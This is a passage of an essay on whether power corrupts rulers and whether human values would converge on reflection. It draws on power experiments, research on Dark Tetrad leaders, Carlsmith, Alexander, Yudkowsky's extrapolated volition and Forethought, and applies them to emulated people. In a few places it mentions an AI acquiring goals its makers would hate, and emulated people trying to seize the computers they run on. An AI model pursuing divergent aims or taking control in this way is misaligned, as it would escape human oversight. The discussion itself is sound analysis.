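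The research behind the distinction is also in some doubt. Lammers had drawn it in a 2009 paper with Janka Stoker and Diederik Stapel, who was later found to have fabricated data in many studies. In that paper's first experiment, with 113 people, the two kinds of power had opposite effects on stereotyping but similar effects on people's readiness to act. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (2019) repeated the experiment with 295 people, found no effect on readiness to act and only partly reproduced the result on stereotyping. In *Social and Personal Power*, the original researchers replied that the new results largely supported theirs, and blamed the differences on changed instructions and an unreliable measure. The dispute is not about why people want power, so it does not refute the 2016 finding, but I have only moderate confidence in that finding.

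### Giving power to students

To learn whether power changes people, researchers have to assign it at random. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the powerful became worse or were worse to begin with.

In an early experiment on the effects of power, David Kipnis (1972) had 28 business students manage workers in a simulated task. Half of them could use powers such as giving raises or transferring employees, and the others could use only persuasion. The managers with powers tried to influence their workers 198 times and relied on persuasion in only 32 of those attempts (16%). Having power also affected how they judged their workers' performance and their own.

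The 16% figure alone is weak evidence of corruption, because people given tools will often use them and the sample was only 28 students. A later pilot study repeated the exercise with nearly the opposite result: managers who had powers used them in only one attempt out of sixteen. Its researchers suggested that blunt use of authority had become less acceptable since 1972. Their sample was also tiny, so the two studies together establish very little.

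In the first experiment of *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) picked 162 of 478 Swiss business students at random as leaders and let them decide how much real money they and their followers would earn. In the basic version, a leader received 220 points and a single follower 190. The leader could accept this, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, in which they gained 150 points and their followers lost 180. Some had three followers, who shared the losses. The followers sat in the same room, but nobody knew who was leading whom.

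The researchers estimated how likely leaders were to choose one of the selfish options:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The earlier model of temptation cannot explain this table. Both selfish options gave the leader 5 points for every 6 that the followers lost, and there was no penalty. Under that model, a leader who gave each point the followers lost less than five-sixths of the weight of a point he gained would be selfish in every version, and a more generous leader would never be selfish.

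Bendahan and colleagues explain the difference by people's reluctance to break a social norm, which they argue power weakens. But a larger prize could also lead a leader to act more selfishly without any change in his character. Suppose a leader gives followers' losses half weight and would give up 40 points to avoid feeling mean. The ordinary selfish option is worth 50 − 30 − 40 = −20 to him, so he refuses it. The more selfish one is worth 150 − 90 − 40 = +20, so he takes it. Adding followers does not change the prize, but it spreads out the loss. Three followers lose 20 points each, where a single follower would lose 60, and this may look less cruel.

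This alternative is no more reassuring about rulers. They can gain a great deal, and they can often spread the harm across so many people that each victim seems to lose hardly anything.

In the second experiment, the researchers first polled the students on what a responsible leader should do. Only 3% favoured the selfish option, and everyone learned the result before playing. All 168 leaders then made five decisions with one follower and the three original options. For the next five decisions, 72 randomly chosen leaders had two more followers, and for the last five they could also choose the most selfish option. Leaders earned $59 on average, which is fairly high for a laboratory experiment.

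Most of the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not be selfish. Among these, 81% of those who gained power broke their own rule by making a selfish choice at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53% of those who stayed at one follower. The estimated chance that a newly powerful leader would be selfish in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% in the first stage to 39% in the last, while it stayed at about 14% for the other leaders.

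Weeks earlier, the students had filled in a personality questionnaire that measured honesty. Honest leaders behaved better at the start, but power increased their selfishness as much as anyone else's. Leaders with high testosterone worsened more after gaining power than those with low testosterone. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) describes later research that linked the hormone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. Bendahan and colleagues measured testosterone but did not administer it, so something else might have caused the difference between the leaders.

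The leaders were anonymous business students, mostly in their early twenties, who held power for part of a day. Nobody could remove them, and they never had to face their followers afterwards. In that respect they were more like sole rulers than officials subject to checks.

### Hundreds of studies of feeling powerful

Most research on power has used weaker methods, such as asking people to remember a time when they had it. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by the management researcher Tyler Sabey, pools 1,712 results from 813 samples with nearly 270,000 participants. It tests a theory that power draws people's attention to rewards and makes them act more freely, while a lack of power makes them watch for threats and hold back. The data support both halves, though having power has larger effects than lacking it. Power seems to change behaviour more through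 people's feelings than through how they think.

In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey compares power to caffeine because it strengthens the tendencies people already have. On average, powerful people are more likely to help others and speak up, but also more likely to be aggressive, make risky decisions and sexually harass people. These averages fit his comparison but don't prove it, because they could look the same if power made some kind people cruel and some cruel people kind.

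A more direct test, described on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, first had people think of either good or bad things about cheating. Power then made those who had thought of good things cheat more and those who had thought of bad things cheat less. Perhaps power makes people trust their own thoughts, whatever they are. If so, a ruler's character at the start would matter a lot, and so would the opinions he had heard most recently.

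Evidence on whether power makes people less kind is mixed. *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) reports that people in powerful roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to prevent harm or help someone at a cost to their own reputation. In one of its studies, which had 150 participants, those who felt more powerful also gave more in an anonymous dictator game.

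*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 results from 48 papers and found that making people feel powerful had no significant overall effect on how kindly they behaved. But people made to feel powerful were much kinder than the comparison groups when others could see them, by 0.75 standard deviations, and less kind when nobody could, by 0.37, though the second difference could be chance. If the pattern is real, the powerful care about their reputations, and a ruler who controlled the newspapers would have less reason to be kind.

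The pattern depends on few studies, and their data have problems. Zhu and colleagues had ten results for visible behaviour, and four of these seem to be two experiments entered twice, because their group sizes and proportions of women match exactly. In five of the thirteen results for unseen behaviour, the published confidence interval does not contain the published effect, and the signs look reversed. If the minus signs are the mistake, the apparent unkindness in unseen behaviour disappears.

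One well-known explanation for the harm power does is that powerful people stop seeing things as others see them. In 2006 the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Those who had just recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. According to FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, a large 2016 attempt to reproduce the effect failed. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, tested for the effect in three more groups. Only one group's results went in the predicted direction, and the combined result was compatible with no effect.

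Field research with real managers is rarer. *Being the boss is not always good* (Foulk) reports a ten-day experiment with 108 managers and leaders, in which feeling powerful worsened how they dealt with other people and left them worse off too. Their work is closer to daily life than drawing a letter on one's forehead in a lab, but still very far from ruling a country. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, a reading list on this research, warns that most of it involves small shifts in power in universities, and tells readers to check any paper connected with Stapel.

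I think power makes people act more on what they already want. Whether this harms others depends on what they want, who is watching and how much they can gain. In Bendahan's experiment, leaders could privately gain a lot at their followers' expense, and most did. No experiment has tested what holding absolute power for ten years does to people.

### Who ends up with power

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that we should worry less about ordinary people and more about a particular kind of person. They use the psychologists' term "Dark Tetrad" for four overlapping traits:

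- Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive people for one's own ends.
- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance, with a strong need for admiration.
- Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness.
- Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering.

Nearly everybody has some of these traits to a small degree, as when someone uses flattery to get promoted. Althaus and Baumann call people malevolent only when at least some of the traits are very strong. They point to Stalin, who gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and turned on former friends. Hitler had a film made of the executions of men who had tried to kill him and, according to Albert Speer, watched it repeatedly. Mao also took pleasure in watching torture. They also list Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Pol Pot and several others, and note that most dictators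 spent enormous sums on their own personality cults.

Malevolent people might gain power more often than others because they want it more and because manipulation helps them get it. Impulsive psychopaths tend to end up in prison, where psychologists study them. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are patient and charming enough to avoid detection, which would mean that researchers know least about them. Many dictators have presented themselves as selfless servants of the nation.

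Research on living leaders has produced similar results. For *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020), Alessandro Nai and Toros had more than 1,800 scholars rate the personalities of 157 leaders. The 14 with autocratic tendencies scored higher than the others on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, though Vladimir Putin also scored relatively high on strategic planning, according to the University of Amsterdam (2020). Angela Merkel and Jacinda Ardern had very favourable profiles, but Nai was unsure whether this reflected their sex or the small number of women in power.

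Scholars may rate a leader as a psychopath partly because they dislike what he does in office, so these scores are not independent evidence about his character. Historians could make the same mistake about past leaders. Althaus and Baumann accept this, and also that political instability or an extreme ideology may explain more of the killing than anyone's personality. But they argue that, at least in an autocracy, one person's character can plausibly make a large difference.

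Nai, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Ripping the public apart*, studied whether politicians with these traits are associated with greater hostility between parties. PsyPost's *Dark personalities in politicians may intensify partisan hatred* reports that the effect is strongest among a politician's biggest fans. Followers who hate a leader's opponents will probably forgive much of what he does wrong.

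We can't tell from any of this how much of an autocrat's cruelty came from his character before he took power. In the earlier example, only 3% of people were ruthless, and selection alone raised that share to 61% among autocrats. The following table, also illustrative, shows two other ways to reach 61%.

| Ruthless people's advantage in gaining power | Decent people whom power makes ruthless | Ruthless rulers in the historical record | Ruthless rulers chosen by lottery |
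|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | None | 61% | 3% |
| 20 times | 37% | 61% | 39% |
| None | 60% | 61% | 61% |

A historian could not tell the rows apart just by counting cruel autocrats. But a random person given absolute power would almost certainly rule decently if the first row is right, and would probably become a tyrant if the last row is. Bendahan's experiments are evidence against the first row, because random students became more selfish when they got more power, though cheating someone of a few francs falls far short of ruthlessness.

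Hereditary monarchs are another possible test of whether power corrupts. Althaus and Baumann suggest that such rulers should be about as likely to be malevolent as anyone else, because they did not compete for the job. If power corrupted most people, most absolute kings should have become tyrants. But kings also differed from a random sample because they grew up among courtiers who obeyed them, and many had ancestors who won the throne by force and might have passed on some of their temperament.

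Althaus and Baumann also name autocratic leaders who did comparatively well, including Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk, Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Juan Carlos I of Spain. Two of these five, Marcus Aurelius and Juan Carlos, were chosen by a predecessor and did not have to compete for power. That fits the view that competition for power selects for worse people, though five hand-picked examples are weak evidence. Lee, who did compete for power, jailed opponents without trial, so even this list depends on a generous standard.

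Some of the cruelty may come from the demands of the position. An autocrat whose generals are plotting may have to arrest them or be killed, and those too gentle to do it rule only briefly, so they make up less of the historical record. A decent person might therefore behave badly because the job required it, without having changed.

### Whether a ruler who had everything would soften

Rulers who are cruel mainly because it is useful might stop when it no longer is. Davidson suggests that people with dark traits often harm others as a means to something else. Someone who already led the world and had very advanced technology would have less reason to do so, and might behave better once their power was secure.

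Abundance gives people choices, which should reduce the number who want to rule. Psychologists have found some support for this. The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* reports that Ena Inesi and her colleagues found that people who lacked power wanted more choice, and that people with plenty of choice strove less for power. They argue in *Power and Choice* that both satisfy the same need for control over one's own life. There is also weak evidence that comfort makes people kinder. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, reports that people of higher social class are slightly more likely to be generous or cooperative, though they are still constrained by laws and neighbours.

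In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley argues that virtual palaces, food and servants would not be enough to satisfy a virtual dictator. He thinks dictators would also want security, the admiration of people near their own rank, the adulation of the masses and the power to make others live as the dictators think they should. They would want to look after their relatives too, including those who still had biological bodies. Much of this requires control of other people's lives.

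The two of them may be describing different desires. Abundance can supply food and palaces but not rank, because only one person in a hundred can be in the top 1%, however rich everyone becomes. It also wouldn't satisfy someone who wants everyone to follow his religion, or someone who enjoys revenge, a motive Davidson himself fears in human rulers.

The desire for security falls in between. On Hobbes's view, a ruler seeks more power because he fears losing what he has. Wealth alone will not calm him, but being certain that nobody could ever challenge him might. He would then be most dangerous before he was certain, while he still had rivals to eliminate. Stalin's worst purge, however, came about a decade after he had beaten his main rivals. He may still have felt threatened, or perhaps no amount of safety could have satisfied him.

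Dearnaley also claims that dictators basically never retire, "other than to the Hague", where international courts try people for war crimes. He says they have made so many enemies that they are no longer safe without power. He wonders whether the world would be better off with a comfortable version of witness protection for dictators who are ready to leave.

Dearnaley gives no figures, and there are exceptions. The Roman emperor Diocletian retired to his palace by the sea, and Julius Nyerere gave up the presidency of Tanzania, a one-party state, in 1985 and lived there in peace. Charles Taylor's case supports Dearnaley better. Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 and accepted exile in Nigeria, which handed him over three years later, and an international court convicted him of war crimes. That was justice for his victims, but it also gave other dictators reason to think that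 an offer of exile may not last. A ruler who fears prosecution might refuse to leave even if he is very rich and no longer enjoys governing.

### People who would not be ruled

Rulers also have to deal with other people's dislike of being ruled. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that hunter-gatherers in small mobile bands stay equal by joining together against the men who try to dominate them. They begin with mockery and criticism, go on to disobedience and shunning, and may kill a man if nothing else stops him.

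This is evidence that both the desire to dominate and resistance to it are common among humans, since the bands would not have needed these customs unless some people wanted to dominate, and the customs would not have worked unless others resented it. The customs also fit the finding that people care strongly about autonomy, because a hunter can join an alliance against a bully without wanting to be in charge.

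The resistance depends on circumstances, though. Members of a band know one another well, anyone with a hunting weapon can kill the strongest man in his sleep, and an unhappy family can leave. Some foragers who settled and stored food, such as those of the Pacific Northwest coast, had chiefs and slaves. The slaves presumably resented their position as much as anyone would, but could not overthrow their masters.

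### What a faithful copy would inherit

A faithful copy of a person would want freedom from other people's control and would begin with very little of it. Somebody else would own the computers he ran on and could pause, edit or sell him. If Lammers is right about motives, people want power most in this situation. An emulated person who had no wish to rule might still try to take control of those computers, and then of the people who maintained them. Secure rights over their own files should therefore make emulated people less interested in power, if they believed the rights would last.

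If power changes people, an emulated copy of a person would share that weakness, and studying the original beforehand might not reveal it. Bendahan's honesty questionnaire predicted how leaders behaved at first but not how much worse they became. The copy's response to power would also depend on details that are easy to get wrong. Sabey's team found that power affects behaviour mostly through feelings, so errors in emulating the chemistry of mood could matter a good deal. Most testosterone comes from outside the brain, so whoever ran the emulation would have to choose a level for it. That choice might change how the copy ruled, if testosterone affects how people use power and doesn't merely correlate with it.

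Copying an emulated person would allow a cleaner experiment than Bendahan's. Researchers could give authority to one copy and withhold it from another. Because the copies would start out identical, any later difference between them would come from the power. However, the copies would be people, and could object to being experimented on as anyone else could. They might also behave well because they guessed it was a test.

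If selection explains most of the record, whom we copy matters far more than what happens to the copies afterward. Althaus and Baumann note that dark traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime, so there would be little reason to expect a malevolent person's copy to outgrow them.

Abundance would help less with an emulated ruler than Davidson hopes. Virtual comforts would cost almost nothing, so he would soon have no reason to harm anyone for them, but he would still have the desires that wealth cannot satisfy. He would also have a new reason never to step down. A biological tyrant who gives up power has to fear a trial or an assassin, but an emulated one would also have to fear that an enemy had a copy of him and could punish it indefinitely.

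## Whether people's values would converge on reflection

Even a ruler whom power never corrupted could remake the world in a way everyone else hated, if his values differed from theirs. Optimists hope that such differences would shrink on reflection, that is, if people worked out what they would value with more knowledge, time and consistency. If everyone's values would converge, it would matter much less who ruled, as long as the ruler reflected before doing anything irreversible.

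### Carlsmith's argument

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith questions the hope that people's values would converge on reflection. He takes the premises that Yudkowsky and his colleagues use to argue that AI is dangerous and asks what they imply about people.

One premise is that some agent will eventually have enough power to reshape the universe to suit its values. Another is that value is fragile. Carlsmith traces the best formal case for this to "extremal Goodhart", a version of the rule that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimises for it. Two standards that agree well over a limited range of options may disagree over the far larger range that a powerful agent can search. The option the agent ranks highest is then no better by the other standard than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing to anybody.

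Failed predictions correct a mind's false beliefs, but Yudkowsky argues that nothing similar corrects its goals. An AI that behaved well in training could resolve its conflicting motives and end up with aims that its makers would hate. Carlsmith asks which part of this does not apply to humans. People also have conflicting motives, which differ from person to person, and resolve them in ways that depend on accidents.

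Yudkowsky's examples of a worthless future include one perfect experience repeated forever and life inside a simulation, but some of his friends would be content with one or the other. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who mainly want to prevent suffering, think in similar ways and read the same blogs. With unlimited power, though, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Selfish people disagree even without philosophical differences, since Bob wants pleasure for Bob and Sally wants it for Sally.

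On these premises, most people are as dangerous to one another as an AI that maximizes paperclips. You could safely give absolute power only to yourself as you are now, because even reading a book or falling in love might shift your values slightly. Carlsmith calls this view the deeper atheism because it drops the trust in human hearts that Yudkowsky keeps. He says that neither he nor Yudkowsky holds it, and that the premises are open to question in many ways. But anyone who accepts them and still trusts other people has to explain why. Carlsmith thinks the claim that people's values would converge on reflection is a convenient explanation that nobody has yet defended.

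### Why people seem to agree

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander suggests why human values might look more alike than they are. His first example is happiness. Scandinavian countries do best when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask about meaning. A child learns the word "happy" from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. All three ideas of happiness give the same answer in these cases, so two people can learn different ones and not notice until they have to compare Finland with Costa Rica.

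Alexander thinks moral systems agree about ordinary cases but diverge at the extremes. Nearly all of them approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Taken to their limits, however, utilitarianism recommends filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality recommends spending all our time singing praise. He compares the systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for several stops and then run to opposite ends of the map. He finds the same divergence in himself, because he tries to follow all the systems at once and recoils from the extreme conclusion of each.

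The title of the post refers to a milder kind of divergence. People with a strong grip usually have strong arms, and the person with the strongest grip still has very strong arms, though rarely the strongest. Alexander doubts that moral systems diverge this mildly, because a believer would find a universe of drugged rats abominable rather than second-best.

The milder kind would do little harm. Suppose two people each score a million possible futures, both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores correlate at 0.95. Each person's favourite will score about 4.86 by their own standard, and the first person's favourite will score 0.95 × 4.86, or about 4.6, by the second's. If the first person becomes dictator, the second therefore gets about 95% of what she would have got as dictator. This share stays the same when they consider more futures.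 With a trillion, the two scores are about 7.1 and 6.8.

Carlsmith's argument therefore holds only if the correlation fails at the extremes. Suppose that enormous power makes another thousand futures possible, whose scores spread ten times as widely and do not correlate. The first person's favourite now scores about 32 for him and, on average, 0 for the second person. If the extreme futures correlate at −0.5, his favourite scores about −16 for her, which is closer to what Alexander describes. In the uncorrelated case, the scores for all 1,001,000 futures would still correlate at about 0.86, so the two people could agree about almost everything and not know that either would be a terrible ruler for the other.

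Nobody knows which of these examples real people resemble. Alexander's evidence comes from moral theories, and most people do not follow a theory to its most extreme conclusions. One reader of Slate Star Codex concluded that people should stay in situations where several moral systems still agree. Another thought this was good advice for everyone now alive, since none of them has the power to do otherwise, but more troublesome for a being that could remake the world. A cautious ruler could still follow the advice, but he would have to give up the futures he liked best, and nobody could make him do so.

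### Two people who want everything

People whose values do not diverge at the extremes can also conflict because they want the same resources for different things. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians who disagree about which exact experience is best, so each wants to turn all available matter into their own favourite. If one of them rules alone, the others get nothing. The table gives illustrative figures for how much of the best possible outcome a person gets from smaller shares.

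| Share of resources | Value grows in line with resources | Value grows with the square root | Satisfied by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 50% | 71% | 100% |
| A tenth | 10% | 32% | 100% |
| One hundredth | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a person values resources in proportion to the square root of her share, she should prefer an even split to a fight for everything that she has a 50% chance of winning. The split is worth 71% as much to her as having everything, while the fight is worth only 50% on average. Someone who values resources in proportion to her share would be indifferent between the two. Most people would probably accept a smaller share for the sake of certainty, so they have good reason to agree to share power before they know who will win it, though anyone who has already won no longer has that reason.

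An even split also gets worse as the number of people grows. If 8 billion people each wanted the whole universe shaped to their own ideal, equal shares would give each of them about 0.001% of the value they could have had alone, even if value grew with the square root of resources. They would do far better if they were easily satisfied or wanted things they could enjoy together.

### Extrapolated volition

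To find out what people have in common, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a powerful AI should work out humanity's volition, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". He illustrates volition with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B.

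This can mean discarding some of what people want now. Suppose Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve is dangerous. If the AI could see that Fred's real motive was hatred, and that Fred hoped to become someone who hated nobody, it would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. The AI would also predict how people would influence one another, because Yudkowsky does not want to know what each person would become in isolation.

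Yudkowsky's plan allows for disagreement. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes were reasonably predictable, consistent and in agreement, and it would give more weight to strong, settled wishes than to weak, confused ones. A firm preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the AI should stop people from destroying cheesecakes but not make us eat them. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should "fail visibly and safely".

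This would protect people from the worst outcomes even if their values differed. Two utilitarians with different favourite experiences would both refuse a universe of paperclips, but the AI would have little basis for choosing between them and might leave most of the future undecided. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values would not converge as one of the plan's main problems, and adds that Yudkowsky considered his essay on the plan obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

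Human rulers could not safely use the same method. Yudkowsky warns that people are too bad at predicting what others would want, and too fond of interfering in their lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his answer. An emulated ruler who could think for a century about what his subjects would really want might predict it better, but he would be as tempted to interfere as anyone.

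### Caring about what other people want

Ann, introduced earlier, wants Ben to have whatever he wants, so Carlsmith's argument doesn't apply to her. Her values include his, so the two cannot diverge completely, even in extreme futures. In the earlier example with a thousand extreme futures, a ruler who gave the other person's scores as much weight as his own would choose a future worth about 23 to each of them, on average.

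Few people care that much about a stranger. If the ruler gave the other person's scores a tenth of the weight of his own, his choice would be worth about 32 to him and 3 to her. The outcome is similar when people compete for resources. Suppose that Ann rules alone, that value grows with the square root of resources, and that she gives Ben's satisfaction a fraction *w* of the weight of her own. Her best choice by her own standard is to give him *w*²/(1 + *w*²) of the resources. If *w* is one tenth, he gets about 1% of the resources and 10% of the value he would get from having them all. If *w* is one half, he gets 20% of the resources and 45% of the value. But if value is proportional to resources, she gives him nothing unless she cares about him at least as much as herself.

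Ann's choice depends greatly on whether her concern for strangers grows in proportion to their number. If she gave each of 8 billion strangers a tenth of her own weight, their claims would add up, and she would choose something very close to an even split. If she gave that weight to everybody else as a group, they would share 1%. The second case seems more realistic, because most people's concern probably does not grow in this way. Even so, 1% of the reachable galaxies could support an enormous number of good lives, while a machine that cared nothing for people would leave them no galaxies.

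The pointer also has to refer to the right thing. Ann might serve what Ben wants now, what she thinks he would want after reflection, or whatever he could most easily come to want. The last would be especially dangerous if Ben were emulated, because Ann could satisfy him by editing his file until he wanted very little. Her concern for other people protects them only if it includes letting them decide how their own wants change.

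### Whether reflection leads anywhere in particular

Byrnes doubts that reflection would lead even one person to a fixed set of values. In *Valence & Normativity*, he contrasts it with mathematics, where accepting certain axioms commits a person to everything that follows from them. Reflection on values is messier because it changes the person doing it. Someone who comes to admire gut feelings, for example, will judge the next question by different rules. She might reach different conclusions depending on which arguments she met first, or keep returning to the same views without being satisfied.

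He therefore worries that extrapolated volition is not well defined, and that equally sensible ways of calculating it would give importantly different answers. He has the same concern about a "long reflection", in which humanity would settle its moral questions before making irreversible choices, because the outcome might depend on the rules of the debate. Byrnes suspects that human values have changed over the generations more like a random walk than progress. The changes would still feel like progress, because each generation judges the past by its own standards.

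Emulation might make it possible to test whether people's values would converge on reflection. Someone could run two copies of one person, give them the same books in a different order, and compare their conclusions after a century of thought. If the copies disagreed about important questions, there would be little hope of agreement between different people, though agreement between the copies would show only that one person's reflection is stable.

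Nobody can do this yet, so the evidence comes from people's current agreements and disagreements. Some moral disputes rest on mistaken beliefs about facts, and Bob's dispute over abortion might be one of them. Better information would end those disputes, and it might also settle many others that people think of as purely moral.

However, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives several reasons to doubt that present agreement shows people's values would converge. People with very different ideals all want health and wealth because these are useful for almost anything. They may disagree once they have plenty of both and start pursuing what they want for its own sake. People also adopt the views of those around them to avoid trouble. For example, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American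 government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Also, hardly anyone has reflected for long. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk from a shared starting point. People who have walked only ten metres must still be close together, whichever way they went, so their closeness is little evidence of where they will be after a hundred miles. Two people walking in directions one degree apart would be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and nearly three kilometres apart after a hundred miles.

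The history of moral change offers evidence both for and against convergence. Many countries have come to condemn slavery and accept democracy, and the World Values Survey has found that people tend to value self-expression more as their societies grow richer. But modern people naturally approve of the changes that produced their own views. Forethought suggests that history could have gone differently if, for example, China had industrialised first or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. *Worldwide divergence of values*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev, reported that values around the world had been moving apart.

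Philosophers have reflected more than most people, and they still disagree about whether consequences or rules matter most, which seems to be evidence against convergence. But Bostrom has suggested that the human brain is poorly suited to philosophy, which might explain the disagreement, and he compares our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Emulated people might do better with more time and edited brains, though those changes would also let them become less alike.

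### Humans alone, or every kind of mind

Anyone who would trust any thoughtful human with power, but no machine, must assume that human values would converge with one another on reflection and not with those of machines. Forethought finds this less likely than either convergence among many kinds of mind or no convergence at all. If strong arguments, or something in the nature of good experiences, pulled people towards the same values, they should pull AIs and aliens too. Otherwise, people would have only their shared biology to bring them together, and it does not seem to shape values precisely enough. To converge, two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, what kinds of brain produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best, including some that nobody has ever had. Forethought compares this to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

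The comparison depends on how much people expect from the future. Forethought asks whether the future would achieve most of its possible value, and assumes that only a narrow range of futures would. Shared human preferences may be far too vague to identify that range, but clear enough to rule out a future of torture and slavery. Byrnes says his doubts about reflection have not weakened his wish to avoid such a future. For people living under a ruler, avoiding the worst futures probably matters more than reaching the best one.

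In his *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes also leaves open whether humans can bring about a good future. If they can, he thinks machines with sufficiently human-like drives probably can too. On this view, the ability depends on having certain motives, whether or not the mind is human. A participant in *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether goodness is a natural concept, goes further and claims that AI models came to grasp it sometime between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. However, AI models learn from human writing, so it is hard to tell whether they have discovered goodness or learned how humans talk about it.

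### A dictator who means well

Several readers of drafts of Forethought's essay thought that even a global dictator would probably bring about an excellent future. They expected that, with good advice, he would work out what was valuable and then want to pursue it. Forethought disagrees, partly because politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry out their plans, not whether the plans are wrong. A dictator with a brilliant AI adviser could do the same.

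People who reflect on their values might refuse to accept what they learn. If there is a moral truth, it could seem alien to most people, and explaining it to them might be like explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. Someone who suspects that reflection would lead him to conclude he should stop favouring his own family may not want it to succeed. Anyone content with his present values can decline to reflect.

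Great wealth would not necessarily make someone generous. Forethought notes that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income.

### Compromise without convergence

Forethought places more hope in bargaining between people who still disagree. If most people wanted a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia and a few wanted to create as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. People who value only bliss and people who value mostly wisdom might also pool their resources to build a society whose members were both blissful and wise, which would suit each group better than having half the resources to itself.

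People with similar values may gain least from such bargains. Two believers who worship different gods want the same temple for incompatible purposes, while either could easily make a deal with someone who cares about forests. The two utilitarians with different favourite experiences would be in the same position as the believers. Agreeing on almost everything doesn't help much if the remaining disagreement is about how to use all resources.

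Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who does. If the threat works, the animal lover loses the resources, and if it fails, the animals suffer. Forethought thinks that even a few threats carried out could cancel much of the value of the future, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness. Partly because of the possible gains from trade, MacAskill raised his estimate of how much of its potential value a surviving civilisation would achieve, from under 1% to between 5% and 10%.

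Compromise depends on many people having something to bargain with. If only a few hold power, the group is less likely to include anyone with good values, and nobody outside it has anything to trade. A dictator who cares a little about others might still leave them 1%, as Ann did, but as a gift he could take back.

Someone who thinks other people's values will never converge with theirs could be led to seize power, since the obvious way to get a future they like is to control more of it. Forethought responds with a rough calculation. If a person with a billionth of the world's power multiplied it a hundredfold, she would improve the future, by her own standard, by about one millionth of what she could achieve with total control. If values do converge widely, she could do more good by reducing the risk of extinction or helping society make better decisions, so she should act as if they will.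 Forethought makes an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, which might include the first person to own a million emulated workers.

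## What copying and selection would do to a population of emulated people

Scanning a brain would be slow and expensive while copying a file would be cheap, so someone who owned a million emulated workers would probably own copies of only a few suitable people. Research on ordinary people, such as how many return a lost wallet, would then be a poor guide to the emulated population. Its character would depend on whom the engineers scanned and which of those people had the most copies.

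### The first people scanned

The first people to volunteer for scanning would be unusual, because the scan would probably destroy the brain. Hanson (1994) suggests in *If Uploads Come First* that many of them might be cryonics patients, who arranged to be frozen at death in the hope of later revival. He expects investors to pay for the work, because a copy of a skilled worker could start earning at once.

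The number of people scanned would depend partly on which technology arrived last. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 random scenarios in which emulation required fast enough computers, a good enough scanner, and the neuroscience to turn a scan into a working model. Computers arrived last in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and the scanner in 8%. Sandberg thinks that if the scanner comes last, a few brains may be the templates for many emulations.

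The order also affects how many copies people could afford. If faster computers were the last thing needed, a million dollars would run at most one emulation. If computers had been fast enough for years, it might run thousands from the start, and billions in the more extreme scenarios. Sandberg warns that the percentages depend heavily on his guesses.

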